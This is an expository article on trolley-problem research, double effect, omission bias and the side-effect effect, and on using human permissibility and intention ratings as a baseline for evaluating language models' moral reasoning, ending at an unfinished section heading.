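# Human Judgements of Moral Permissibility and Intention as a Baseline for Evaluating AI Moral Reasoning

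## The two judgements and what it means to use them as a baseline

Psychologists study moral judgement by giving people a short written story, called a vignette, in which someone does harm in the course of doing some good. They often ask whether the agent was morally allowed to act that way. The answer is a permissibility judgement, given as a yes or no or as a rating on a scale. They also often ask whether the agent intended the harm, and the answer is an intention judgement. In recent years researchers have put the same stories and questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the replies with those of people. The human answers, usually averaged for each story, are the human baseline. What a gap between model and baseline means depends on the exact question and on what the researchers want the human answers for.

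### The trolley pair

Both questions developed around an example from philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a narrow track where five men are working onto another where one man is working. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander. In the switch case, the driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by shoving him into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said the shove was impermissible.

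An act can be permissible without being required. Of the people who approved of Foot's driver turning the trolley, some told Thomson that he must turn it, and others, with some discomfort, said only that he may. Both groups would answer yes if asked whether turning it is permissible, so a researcher who asks what the agent *should* do is asking a different question.

The two cases differ in how the one death relates to the rescue. On the footbridge, the harm is a means to the rescue, because the trolley stops by hitting the man. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, which accompanies the rescue but does not help bring it about. Thomson offered a test for whether an agent uses the one to save the five, which is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander at the switch can still save the five, but the bystander on the bridge cannot, because there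 is nobody left to push.

Foot distinguished what an agent intends from what they only foresee by looking at the agent's plan. On her definition, an agent intends, in the strict sense, whatever they aim at as an end or as a means to that end, however much they regret it. They foresee, but do not intend, what they only expect to follow. The tram driver does not intend the death of the man on the track. If the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. A judge who hangs an innocent man to appease a mob holding five hostages does intend the man's death, because the plan requires it. If the victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

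Two more distinctions are independent of this one. The first is between harm by commission, which an agent causes by acting, and harm by omission, which an agent fails to prevent. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person by commission, while one who walks on lets five die by omission. Harm by omission can be intended, not merely foreseen. In Foot's example, someone withholds food from a beggar so that he will die and medical researchers can have his body.

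Harm is evitable if it would not have happened had the agent chosen otherwise, and inevitable if it would have happened anyway. Foot's illustration is a party of cavers whose fat leader has stuck fast in the mouth of the cave while the water rises behind him. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave and he will drown with the others whatever they do, and in the other version rescuers will free him in due course. (In both trolley cases the one death is evitable.)

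Experimenters can vary these features separately. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents each of its stories in all eight combinations. In one story, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it. In the inevitable version, a city construction mandate would have closed the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor fails to stop it.

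### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction between intending and foreseeing carries moral weight in a principle from Catholic moral theology, which scholars usually trace to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces a formulation that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold at once:

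1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for letting the bad effect happen.

The switch case meets all four conditions. Throwing a switch is morally indifferent in itself. The bystander wants the five to live and would be glad to see the workman jump clear. Diverting the trolley saves the five whether or not anyone is on the side track, and most people would grant that saving five lives at the loss of one is a grave reason. The footbridge case meets the fourth condition equally well, because the numbers are the same, but it fails the third, because the man's body stops the trolley. It therefore also fails the second, because anyone who adopts a plan intends the means it relies on. One could argue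 that it fails the first as well, because a shove is an assault whatever its consequences. Thomson's own explanation was close to this last point. She held that toppling a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights, while turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's.

Foot's example of merchants who sold oil for cooking, knowing it was poisonous, shows why the fourth condition is needed. Their plan did not involve anyone's death, but they were still murderers. Some versions of the doctrine also require the agent to keep the foreseen harm as small as possible.

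Researchers ask about permissibility and intention together because the doctrine makes what an agent may do depend partly on what the agent intends. Someone who judges along its lines should give higher intention ratings and lower permissibility ratings when a harm is a means than when it is a side effect. A researcher who asks only about permissibility can't tell whether people reject the shove because they see the man's death as part of the plan or because they recoil from the physical contact. With both ratings, she can at least check whether the two move together across stories. Cushman and Young (2011) report evidence that the means/side-effect distinction affects moral judgement through the intentions people attribute, and that the act/omission distinction does so primarily through the causes they attribute.

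Even if the two ratings were closely linked, some people could still reject the doctrine. In Thomson's "loop" variant, the side track bends back towards the five, so they survive only because the one man's body stops the trolley. By the vanishing test the man is now a means, but Thomson thought it was still permissible to turn the trolley. T. M. Scanlon and others deny that intentions bear on permissibility in this way. In their view, a bad aim shows a fault in how the agent deliberated but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. A participant who shares that view can consistently answer that the agent intended the harm and that the act was permissible.

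Intention ratings also face what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Foot's cavers might protest that they never wanted to kill the fat man, only to blast him out of the cave. Foot thought this excuse ridiculous but admitted that the rule excluding it is hard to state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. A low intention rating for the shove on the footbridge is therefore ambiguous. The participant may have missed the structure of the story, or may have understood it and concluded that the agent needed a heavy body on the track but didn't need the man to die.

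### Neighbouring questions

People judge whether an act is permissible differently from how much blame or punishment it deserves. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers who both skid off a snowy road. One hits a tree and the other kills a girl. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet in Massachusetts the first can expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison. Cushman gave the same stories to separate groups and asked each a different question: how wrong the behaviour was, where it lay on a scale from "Permissible" to "Forbidden", how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment. Ratings of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on what the agent believed and wanted, whereas blame and punishment depended considerably more on whether anyone came to harm. In *Mental states*, a review of later work, Kupfer et al.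 (2026) also conclude that the weight people give to mental states and to outcomes varies with the type of judgement.

It is less settled whether people distinguish permissibility from wrongness. In Cushman's data the two judgements were nearly indistinguishable. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues for keeping them separate because people usually ask whether an act is permissible before anyone has done it, and whether it was wrong afterwards, when they can consider the agent's reasons. In his experiment on a version of the switch case, 65% of participants called switching permissible. If "wrong" meant "impermissible", about 35% of a second group should have called it morally wrong, but 49% did. He also lists studies that found little or no such difference. Until this is settled, it seems prudent to compare a model only with people who answered the same wording.

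"Did she intend the harm?" and "Did she harm him intentionally?" are also easy to confuse. The first is about what the agent aimed at. The second is about whether she acted intentionally, and people will say that an agent brought something about intentionally even when the agent did not aim at it, more readily if they disapprove. Psychologists call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect, after Joshua Knobe, who demonstrated it. The encyclopedia's example is a man who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. The workman's death is no more part of his plan than it would be if he were diverting the trolley to save five people, yet it is tempting to say that he intended it. This makes it harder to treat a correlation between permissibility and intention ratings as support for double effect, because the doctrine requires judgements of intention to influence judgements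 of permissibility, and disapproval may instead be influencing the judgements of intention.

### Asking a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers fit it to very large amounts of writing and then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. It produces text by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. To get a judgement, a researcher prompts the model with the vignette, the question and the permitted answers. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to one, for models that expose their probabilities. They asked chat systems to state the answer directly, and they caution against comparing results across the two methods.

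Repeated samples differ because the program normally draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If the model assigns option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the chance of drawing it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3 at temperature *T* = 1, about fourteen of twenty samples will be "yes". At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.84, and as *T* approaches zero the answer is almost always "yes". Fränken and colleagues used *T* = 1, with twenty samples per prompt from GPT-4 and five from Claude 2.1, both models from 2023, and treated each model as a set of "simulated participants". The phrase is convenient but a little misleading, because a model's samples are all drawn from one distribution, while human participants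 each bring their own history to a story.

### Three uses of the human answers

In an invented test item, a river is flooding a town. Ines, who runs the sluices, can divert the water from a street where five people are trapped into a street where one man is asleep in a cellar. She knows he is there and has no time to warn him. She diverts the water, the five survive and the man drowns. Suppose 72 of 100 people call her action permissible, and on a scale from 1 to 7 they give an average of 2 for whether she intended the drowning. A model also gives 2 for intention, but in 19 of 20 samples it answers that her action was impermissible.

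A researcher may treat the human answers as a description of people's views that the model should predict, for instance to test a survey before paying respondents. The model does badly at this, since it answered "yes" 5% of the time and people did so 72% of the time. A model that always answered "yes" would also be wrong, by 28 points, and an ideal model would answer "yes" 72% of the time. Whether Ines acted permissibly is irrelevant for this purpose. The researcher may even have asked the wrong question, because a model could answer "no" about Ines and still estimate, if asked, that about 70% of people would say "yes".

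Someone else may treat the human answers as a level of skill, which a model can fall short of, reach or exceed, whereas it cannot exceed a description. Most adults can tell from a story like this one what Ines knew, what her plan required and what would have happened if she had left the sluices alone. On this reading, the intention rating counts in the model's favour, because Ines's plan does not depend on the drowning. The "no" on permissibility is harder to score, because 28 people gave the same answer and presumably understood the story. Evidence that the model lacks a skill would have to come from further items, such as one where it still answers "no" when the cellar is empty, or one where it changes its answer when Ines has a different name.

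The human answers can also serve as a standard of correctness. The model's "no" would then be an error, and a developer might train the model to stop giving it. The 28 people would also be wrong, and so would Thomson on the closely parallel switch case, because in 2008 she reversed her position and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Anyone who uses the majority answer this way needs to argue that it is correct, which is disputed. Nie and colleagues computed their score the same way as accuracy but called it "agreement" because they did not want to imply that a higher score is necessarily better.

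## Experiments on what changes people's judgements

The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways. In the footbridge case, the man's death is a means to the rescue, the agent physically touches him, and the agent brings someone who was safe into danger. Any of these differences could explain why people accept the killing in the switch case but reject it in the footbridge case. Psychologists have tried to separate them by writing pairs of stories that differ in a single detail. Researchers who test language models have borrowed both the stories and the expectations about how the answers should shift.

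### Means, contact and muscle

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, presented 32 stories to website visitors and analysed ratings from 332 people, on a scale from 1 ("Forbidden") through 4 ("Permissible") to 7 ("Obligatory"). Four of the stories show how they were paired. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, and the man's body stops it before it reaches five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man into the boxcar's path, with the same result. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but doesn't. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Evan's story differs from Frank's because he doesn't touch the victim, from Jeff's because he acts, and from Dennis's because he uses the victim as a means of stopping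 the boxcar.

On average, participants rated Evan's act 0.50 points below Dennis's, 0.70 points below Jeff's omission and 1.07 points above Frank's shove. Each of the three contrasts had six such pairs. All eighteen differences went in the expected direction, and seventeen were statistically significant.

| Contrast | Average difference over six pairs | Smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rated above commission | 0.89 | 0.26 and 1.69 |
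| Side effect rated above means | 0.46 | 0.24 and 1.12 |
| No contact rated above contact | 0.47 | 0.10 and 1.07 |

The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, which is central to double effect, moved the ratings about half as far as the distinction between acting and omitting. One pair of scenarios, about a burning, accounts for much of the difference between means and side effect, and without it the average falls to 0.32. The effect is reliable but small, and a test with only a few items or respondents could easily miss it. In the classic trolley pair, Frank's shove scores 1.57 points below Dennis's lever, but about two thirds of that gap lies between Frank and Evan, and the distinction can't explain that part because both men use the victim as a means.

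People were also poor at explaining the means/side-effect distinction. Cushman and colleagues showed participants their own two ratings and asked them to explain the difference. For act/omission differences, 81% of explanations were adequate, compared with 32% for means/side-effect differences. Cushman and Greene (2011) conclude that people can judge in line with a principle well known to philosophers without being explicitly aware of it.

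What exactly is wrong with the shove, if not only that it uses the man? Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, suspected that touching him was not the point either. They proposed a factor called personal force, which is present when the force that strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing somebody with a pole involves personal force without contact. Dropping him through a trapdoor involves neither, because gravity does the work. They stopped people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version of the footbridge story. The pole was no more acceptable than bare hands, and it made no difference whether the agent worked the trapdoor from beside the victim or from a distance. But the pole was less acceptable than the trapdoor, by 0.40 of a standard deviation. (The manuscript gives 620 participants, while the four groups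 it lists add up to 468, so the size of the sample is uncertain.)

A second experiment, with 91 volunteers, described a speedboat that could reach five drowning swimmers only if it lost a passenger. On the seven-point scale, pushing him out by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing him out with an oar 2.33, while accelerating so that he tumbled off the back averaged 3.30. The groups were small, but the pattern matched the footbridge results.

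Greene and colleagues then asked whether personal force matters when the harm is only a side effect, and went back to the ratings that Cushman, Young and Hauser had collected. They sorted the nineteen stories about actions into four kinds, with these average ratings:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm is a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Force lowers the rating only when the harm is a means. Using someone as a means lowers the rating by 1.61 points when force is involved and by 0.67 points when it isn't. Because the two factors interact, the result of an experiment that varies only one of them depends on how the other was set.

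Researchers dispute whether using someone as a means affects judgements when no force is involved. It did in the reanalysis, but not in a new experiment by Greene and colleagues with 366 people. The experiment compared Thomson's loop, where the one man's body stops the trolley, with a version in which a heavy weight behind the man stops it, so that his death is a side effect. Participants found the two equally acceptable. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) had reported a difference in a large web study. Greene and colleagues attribute that difference to the wording, because the earlier loop story called the victim a "heavy object" and the story it was compared with did not. Their objection to the wording is good, but their new result is weak evidence that there is no effect. The two groups had 152 and 74 members, and a conventional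 test on groups of that size would detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation only about three times in ten. Most of the differences between means and side-effect cases in the 2006 data were about that small.

The gap between the two classic cases is well established. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), in which laboratories around the world tried to replicate 28 published findings, put versions of both cases to almost 7,000 people. Of these, 71% called diverting the trolley permissible and 17% called the shove permissible. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every group of cultures, but the evidence for its interaction with intention was clear only in the Western ones.

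### Harm that would have happened anyway

Foot's trapped caver will drown with his companions if they do nothing, and many people find killing him with dynamite easier to accept for that reason. Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), in *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, tested whether this matters using 24 stories in which the reader can kill one person to save others. They varied whether the victim would die in any case, how physically direct the killing was, whether the reader's own life was at risk and whether the killing was intentional. All four factors affected people's judgements.

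Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, gave the same stories to students at Princeton and at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and analysed responses from 74 of them. Averaged over the other conditions, the Princeton students called the killing "morally appropriate" 69% of the time when the death was inevitable and 51% when it was avoidable, compared with 56% and 44% in Hong Kong. Two groups of students are not enough to establish how far such effects vary between cultures. Inevitability was the strongest of the three factors. Once the other factors were set aside, it accounted for 40% of the remaining variation, against 31% for whether the reader's own life was at stake and 25% for directness.

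These figures are probably less reliable than they look. Each story had a direct and an indirect version, but the victim's death was either inevitable in both or avoidable in both. Comparing inevitable with avoidable deaths therefore means comparing different stories, which may differ in other ways too. Moore and colleagues report that the effect also holds when they treat the stories, rather than the people, as the sample, which eases this concern. A cleaner design would use an inevitable and an avoidable version of the same story, as Fränken and colleagues later did for language models.

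Even the matched versions don't always isolate the factor they target. In a story about a submarine, the reader either shoves a hatch open onto an unconscious crewmate or releases the hatch with a switch, which is a fair test of directness. In another story, the reader is in a rowboat that can carry only two of three freezing children, and either throws a child overboard or rows away from one still in the water. The second action is less direct, but it is also close to leaving a child to die rather than killing one.

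### Omissions

The preference for omissions is the largest effect in Cushman, Young and Hauser's data, and psychologists had documented it well before their study. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) told 57 students about John, who is to play a tennis final against the far better Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. In both endings John wants Ivan to get ill, and Ivan spends the night with a stomach ache.

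Of the 57 participants, 37 rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and one rated it as worse. Ratings split in nearly the same way for a story about a witness who either lies to the police or withholds what she saw. Participants saw the endings side by side and had to write down their reasons, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Among those who rated the endings differently, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

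Perhaps they thought that someone who speaks up must want the harm more. Spranca and colleagues checked this with 36 people by rewriting the omission so that John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Thirty-three of them said that John's intention was the same in both endings, and ten of those 33 still rated the recommendation as more immoral. So the effect survives when intention is equal, but in a much smaller share of people. (The new version also left out what happened to Ivan and asked the question differently, so the drop may have other causes.)

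Perceived causation is a better explanation for why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Of the 26 people who favoured the omission in the original tennis story and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that John did more to cause the stomach ache when he spoke and that this was why they judged him more harshly. This fits Cushman and Young's later finding that the act/omission distinction affects moral judgements mainly through perceived causes. Spranca and colleagues think these participants were mistaken, since whether Ivan got a stomach ache depended on John's choice in both endings.

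People prefer inaction even when no one has bad motives. In another experiment, 48 people rated medical decisions, such as whether to treat an infection that has a 20% chance of causing brain damage with a procedure that has a 15% chance of causing it. Across all the cases, including those with the risks reversed, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. Most of them still preferred the lower risk. They favoured the more dangerous inaction in 13% of comparisons and the more dangerous treatment in 2%.

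Spranca and colleagues call this pattern "omission bias" because they hold that the distinction between acts and omissions has no moral weight in itself. Many philosophers disagree. A model that rates John's two endings equally departs from the human baseline, but on Spranca and colleagues' view it avoids a mistake.

### What actually happens

In some endings of the tennis story, the plan fails and Ivan wins. Only eight of the 57 students thought that John behaved worse when Ivan fell ill than when he did not. This agrees with Cushman's 2008 finding that outcomes mainly affect judgements of blame and punishment.

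He varied belief, desire, consequence and causation separately, which allowed a sharper test of how the outcome affects judgements. Suppose someone tries to poison a rival and fails, and the rival then dies of an unrelated cause. People blame the would-be poisoner less than if the rival had lived, apparently because the death he did not cause draws blame away from him. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility did not show this pattern.

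The wording of a question helps determine which details should affect a language model's answer. A model that ignores the outcome is close to the human pattern when asked whether an act was permissible, but not when asked how much to punish. Nearly all of these stories concern physical harm. Young and Saxe (2011) found that judgements follow distinct patterns in different moral domains, so intention may not carry the same weight in a story about a sexual taboo as in one about a poisoning.

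### The chairman and the environment

The side-effect effect goes back to two experiments that Joshua Knobe reported in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). In one, he asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Half of the participants read the same story, except that the programme *helps* the environment and the chairman cares just as little about helping it.

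In both versions, the chairman aims only at profit, and he foresees the effect on the environment but is indifferent to it. When he harmed the environment, 82% of respondents said he did so intentionally, compared with 23% when he helped it.

In Knobe's second experiment, a lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, and a sergeant warns him that this will put soldiers in the line of fire. The lieutenant replies that he only wants control of the hill. In the matching version, the move takes soldiers *out* of the line of fire. There were 42 new participants. Of those who read the harmful version, 77% said that he put the soldiers in the line of fire intentionally, while 30% of those who read the helpful version said that he took them out intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent a lot of blame for the harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the help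 (1.4). Those who assigned more praise or blame were more likely to call the effect intentional.

These are intentionality judgements. When Knobe later asked whether it had been the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, far fewer people agreed.

The finding is about as secure as any in the field. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues gave the chairman story to nearly 8,000 people with a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help, a difference of 1.75 standard deviations, which is somewhat larger than Knobe's own. The means/side-effect differences in the 2006 pairs are all much smaller. It is less clear why people answer this way, and the main explanations differ on what it would mean if a language model did not.

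Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. On this view, people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly, and a model that treats both versions alike has not fully learned the concept. Others, including Bertram Malle and Thomas Nadelhoffer, have argued that the wish to blame the chairman distorts a judgement that should concern only his state of mind. If they are right, the model that treats both versions alike is more accurate. Kupfer et al. call the wider phenomenon "backwards inference" from the outcome to the mind.

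Blame cannot fully explain people's judgements of intention. In another of Knobe's experiments, the boss of a company in Nazi Germany, who cares only about profit, knowingly makes a change that breaks a racial identification law. Presumably few participants blamed him for that, but 81% said that he violated the law intentionally. When the change happened to comply with the law, 30% said that he fulfilled it intentionally. Richard Holton argues that breaking a rule intentionally requires only knowing that you are breaking it, whereas following one intentionally requires being guided by it. This explanation does not rely on blame, and it also covers the chairman's case if harming the environment breaks a norm.

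Edouard Machery thinks that morality doesn't explain these judgements. In his story, a man goes to buy the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, he is told that it now costs a dollar more. He says that he doesn't care, and 95% of participants said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In the other version, he is told that it comes in a free commemorative cup. He says that he doesn't care about that either, and 45% said that he got the cup intentionally. On Machery's account, people think that someone who knowingly incurs a cost to get a benefit does so intentionally, and they see the damage to the environment as a cost of the chairman's profits.

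The result may also come from forcing people to answer yes or no. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that saying "he did not harm it intentionally" sounds like letting the chairman off, so people avoid saying it. Steve Guglielmo and Malle's findings support a similar view. When people could choose between several descriptions, most preferred to say that the chairman *knowingly* harmed the environment. The dispute is still open, and it also applies to later studies that gave the chairman story to language models.

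### A model that computes intention and permissibility

The experiments show which details affect people's judgements, but not how a person gets from a story to a rating. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues proposed a detailed model of that process in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). The model takes a causal diagram of the story, infers what the agent wanted, tests which outcomes the agent intended, and then combines intention with outcomes to predict permissibility. The version below is slightly simplified, and its numbers are invented.

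The diagram has a point for the agent's choice, a point for each event that may follow and arrows from causes to effects. The agent attaches a value to each event. Suppose that every death counts as −1. At the switch, acting leads to one death and is worth −1, and refraining leads to five and is worth −5. The model assumes that people usually, though not always, choose the better option:

Pr(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*U*(act) − *U*(refrain)])),

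where *U* is the value of an option and *β* measures how consistently the agent picks the better one. With *β* = 5, the bystander is practically certain to throw the switch.

The model classes an outcome as intended if the man at the switch would no longer have a reason to act were that outcome certain to happen anyway. If the five were going to survive anyway, throwing the switch would be worth −1 and refraining 0, so he would leave it alone. The model therefore classes saving them as intended. If the workman were going to die anyway, throwing the switch would be worth −1 and refraining −6, so he would still throw it. The workman's death was not part of his reason for acting, so the model classes it as unintended.

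In the footbridge case, the shove causes the collision, and the collision saves the five. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, it would stop without the shove, and the agent would gain nothing by shoving him. The model therefore counts both the collision and the rescue as intended. This is nearly the reverse of Thomson's vanishing test. Thomson removes the victim and asks whether the plan would still work, whereas the model assumes the harm will happen anyway and tests whether the agent would still have a reason to act.

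An observer can't see the agent's values and has to infer them from the choice. Suppose that one bystander in twenty hates the workman and values his death at +10. This man would throw the switch even if the five were safe, or if the workman were doomed anyway. He would lose his reason to throw it only if both outcomes were guaranteed, so under the model he intended both. But ordinary bystanders throw the switch too, so the observer learns almost nothing from seeing it thrown, and the probability that the agent intended the death stays at about 5%. If the main track had been empty, an ordinary bystander would have diverted the trolley less than 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bystander who did so wanted the workman dead rises to 89%.

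Permissibility comes last. A simple form of the rule is

permissibility = *a* + *b* × (lives saved − lives lost) − *c* × Pr(death intended),

with *a*, *b* and *c* chosen to fit people's ratings. Both cases save a net four lives, so the first two terms are equal. The probability that the agent intended the death is about 0.05 at the switch and close to 1 on the footbridge, and the predicted gap is 0.95*c*. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their model accounts for ratings of both intention and permissibility in classic and new trolley problems.

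The model has some obvious gaps when compared with the other experiments. Frank's push and Evan's lever have the same diagram, so it predicts equal ratings, but Cushman, Young and Hauser found a difference of more than a point. The model does not represent personal force. It also treats the man on Thomson's loop like the man on the footbridge, because his body stops the trolley in both cases. It therefore predicts a clear difference between the loop and its heavy-weight version, but the human results on that comparison conflict.

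The 2015 model also faces the old problem of closeness. Suppose the researcher draws the footbridge diagram with "the man's body stops the trolley" and "the man dies" as separate events. If his death were guaranteed but the collision were not, the agent would still have to shove him, so the model classifies the death as unintended. Greene and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their human participants, and conclude that psychologists need a theory of how people divide an action into events. The 2015 model doesn't supply one, because the researcher makes that division when drawing the diagram.

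## How the ratings are collected, and how the method changes them

Many of the differences psychologists have found between ratings of different kinds of story are half a point or less on a seven-point scale. Study design choices unrelated to the morality of the story, such as which item people read first, can move ratings by more than that. Anyone who compares a language model with a human baseline therefore needs to know how researchers collected the human ratings.

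### Building a rating study

Psychologists have usually written vignettes by hand, which gives them control over the details but yields few items. Fränken and colleagues instead had GPT-4 fill in a template with slots for the agent, the action, the harm, the good outcome and an outside cause that would make the harm inevitable. GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, so they generated the two structures separately and supervised that stage themselves. They then varied whether the harm was avoidable and whether it came from an action or an omission.

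The next step is to check that the versions of a story differ only where they should. If the harms were worse in the means versions, people would rate those versions lower for that reason alone. In a separate study, Fränken and colleagues had 80 people read short descriptions of a harm or a good outcome and rate each on a seven-point scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The ratings did not differ credibly between the means and side-effect versions. Harm and good were less evenly matched. The severe harms were rated 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, but the very good outcomes were rated only 0.69 points better than the mildly good ones, so the severe stories are weighted more towards harm. The main experiment used only the mild stories, because the group had found earlier that severe harm can overshadow everything else. Its ratings therefore concern outcomes such as a temporarily closed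 park and may not apply to deaths.

Researchers can also reuse items that someone else has tested. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen and colleagues (2014) revised 46 published dilemmas to make their length, style and question format more uniform, and classified them by personal force, evitability, intention and who benefits. They also published norms, which are average ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant, and how emotionally arousing, people found each dilemma, to help later researchers choose comparable items. The norms come from the Spanish versions, so a researcher who applies them to the English text is assuming that translation does not change the ratings. Nie and colleagues took some of their moral stories from this set.

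The researcher then has to choose an answer format. A yes/no question gives a percentage, which is easy to compare with a model's probability of answering "yes". But it gives the same result for a story that everyone finds barely acceptable as for one that everyone finds perfectly fine. A scale records how strongly people feel, but the meaning of a number depends on the labels. Cushman, Young and Hauser labelled 4, the midpoint of their scale, "Permissible". O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people how far they agreed that an act was wrong, on a scale whose midpoint meant neither agreement nor disagreement.

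Participants may each see one version of a story (a between-participants design) or several (a within-participants design). A within-participants design needs fewer people, because each person's ratings can be compared, but it also lets them notice what the researcher has varied. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) reports a study in which people evaluated policies that either did some harm to prevent a greater one or let the greater harm happen. When people saw both options together, their approval was affected by the total harm but not by the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

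Fränken and colleagues used a within-participants design. Each of 100 people rated 16 items for both permissibility and intention, two from each of the eight conditions, which gave 20 ratings for each of the 80 items. A person rating the sixteenth item has already seen fifteen others, while a language model usually gets each item in a fresh conversation. Using only each person's ratings of their first item would make the comparison closer but would discard most of the data.

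Most recent studies recruit through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people do short tasks for pay. Nie and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the US and UK on Prolific, paid them the equivalent of $12 an hour to answer five or six stories each, and rejected answers from people who spent too little time. O'Hara and colleagues recruited 845 people on Mechanical Turk and dropped 105 of them, nearly all for leaving early. Up to a hundred more may have rushed, but removing them as well did not change the results. Careless raters shrink the measured differences between stories. If a fifth of participants answer at random, a true gap of 0.50 points between two stories will appear as 0.40.

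Researchers preregister a study by publicly posting their predictions and planned analysis, with a date, before collecting any answers. This guards against choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the data because it gives a tidier result. Fränken and colleagues preregistered the direction of every effect they expected, so readers can see that the effect for acts and omissions did not match the prediction.

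### The regression

Averaging the ratings in each condition ignores the fact that some people are lenient and some stories are unusual. Psychologists now usually handle both with a mixed-effects regression. For the design just described, it can take this form, where *i* stands for a participant and *j* for an item:

ratingᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁·sideⱼ + *β*₂·omissionⱼ + *β*₃·inevitableⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

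The variable *side* is 1 if the harm is a side effect and 0 if it is a means, and the next two variables are coded in the same way. *β*₀ is the expected rating of an evitable harm that the agent causes by acting and uses as a means. *β*₁ is how much the expected rating changes when the harm is a side effect instead and the other two features stay the same. The *β* coefficients are the fixed effects, which the researcher wants to know. The random effects are *u*ᵢ, how far participant *i*'s ratings lie above or below everyone else's, and *w*ⱼ, the same difference for item *j*. The regression assumes that each set of random effects follows a bell curve around zero, and it estimates how wide the curve is. The remaining variation is noise, *ε*ᵢⱼ.

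Suppose that *β*₀ is 4.0 and *β*₁ is 0.3. A lenient participant (*u* = 0.8) reads a story in which the agent acts and causes an evitable harm as a side effect. People tend to rate this story lower because of its particular details (*w* = −0.5). The predicted rating is 4.0 + 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 4.6.

Treating items as random matters because researchers want to draw conclusions about means and side effects in general, not just about the ten stories they wrote. Suppose the true gap between the two versions varies from story to story with a standard deviation of half a point. With ten stories, the standard error of the average gap can't fall below 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 points, even with a million participants. A regression without the item term would leave out this variation, and its standard error would be far too small.

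### Twenty-five yes/no answers

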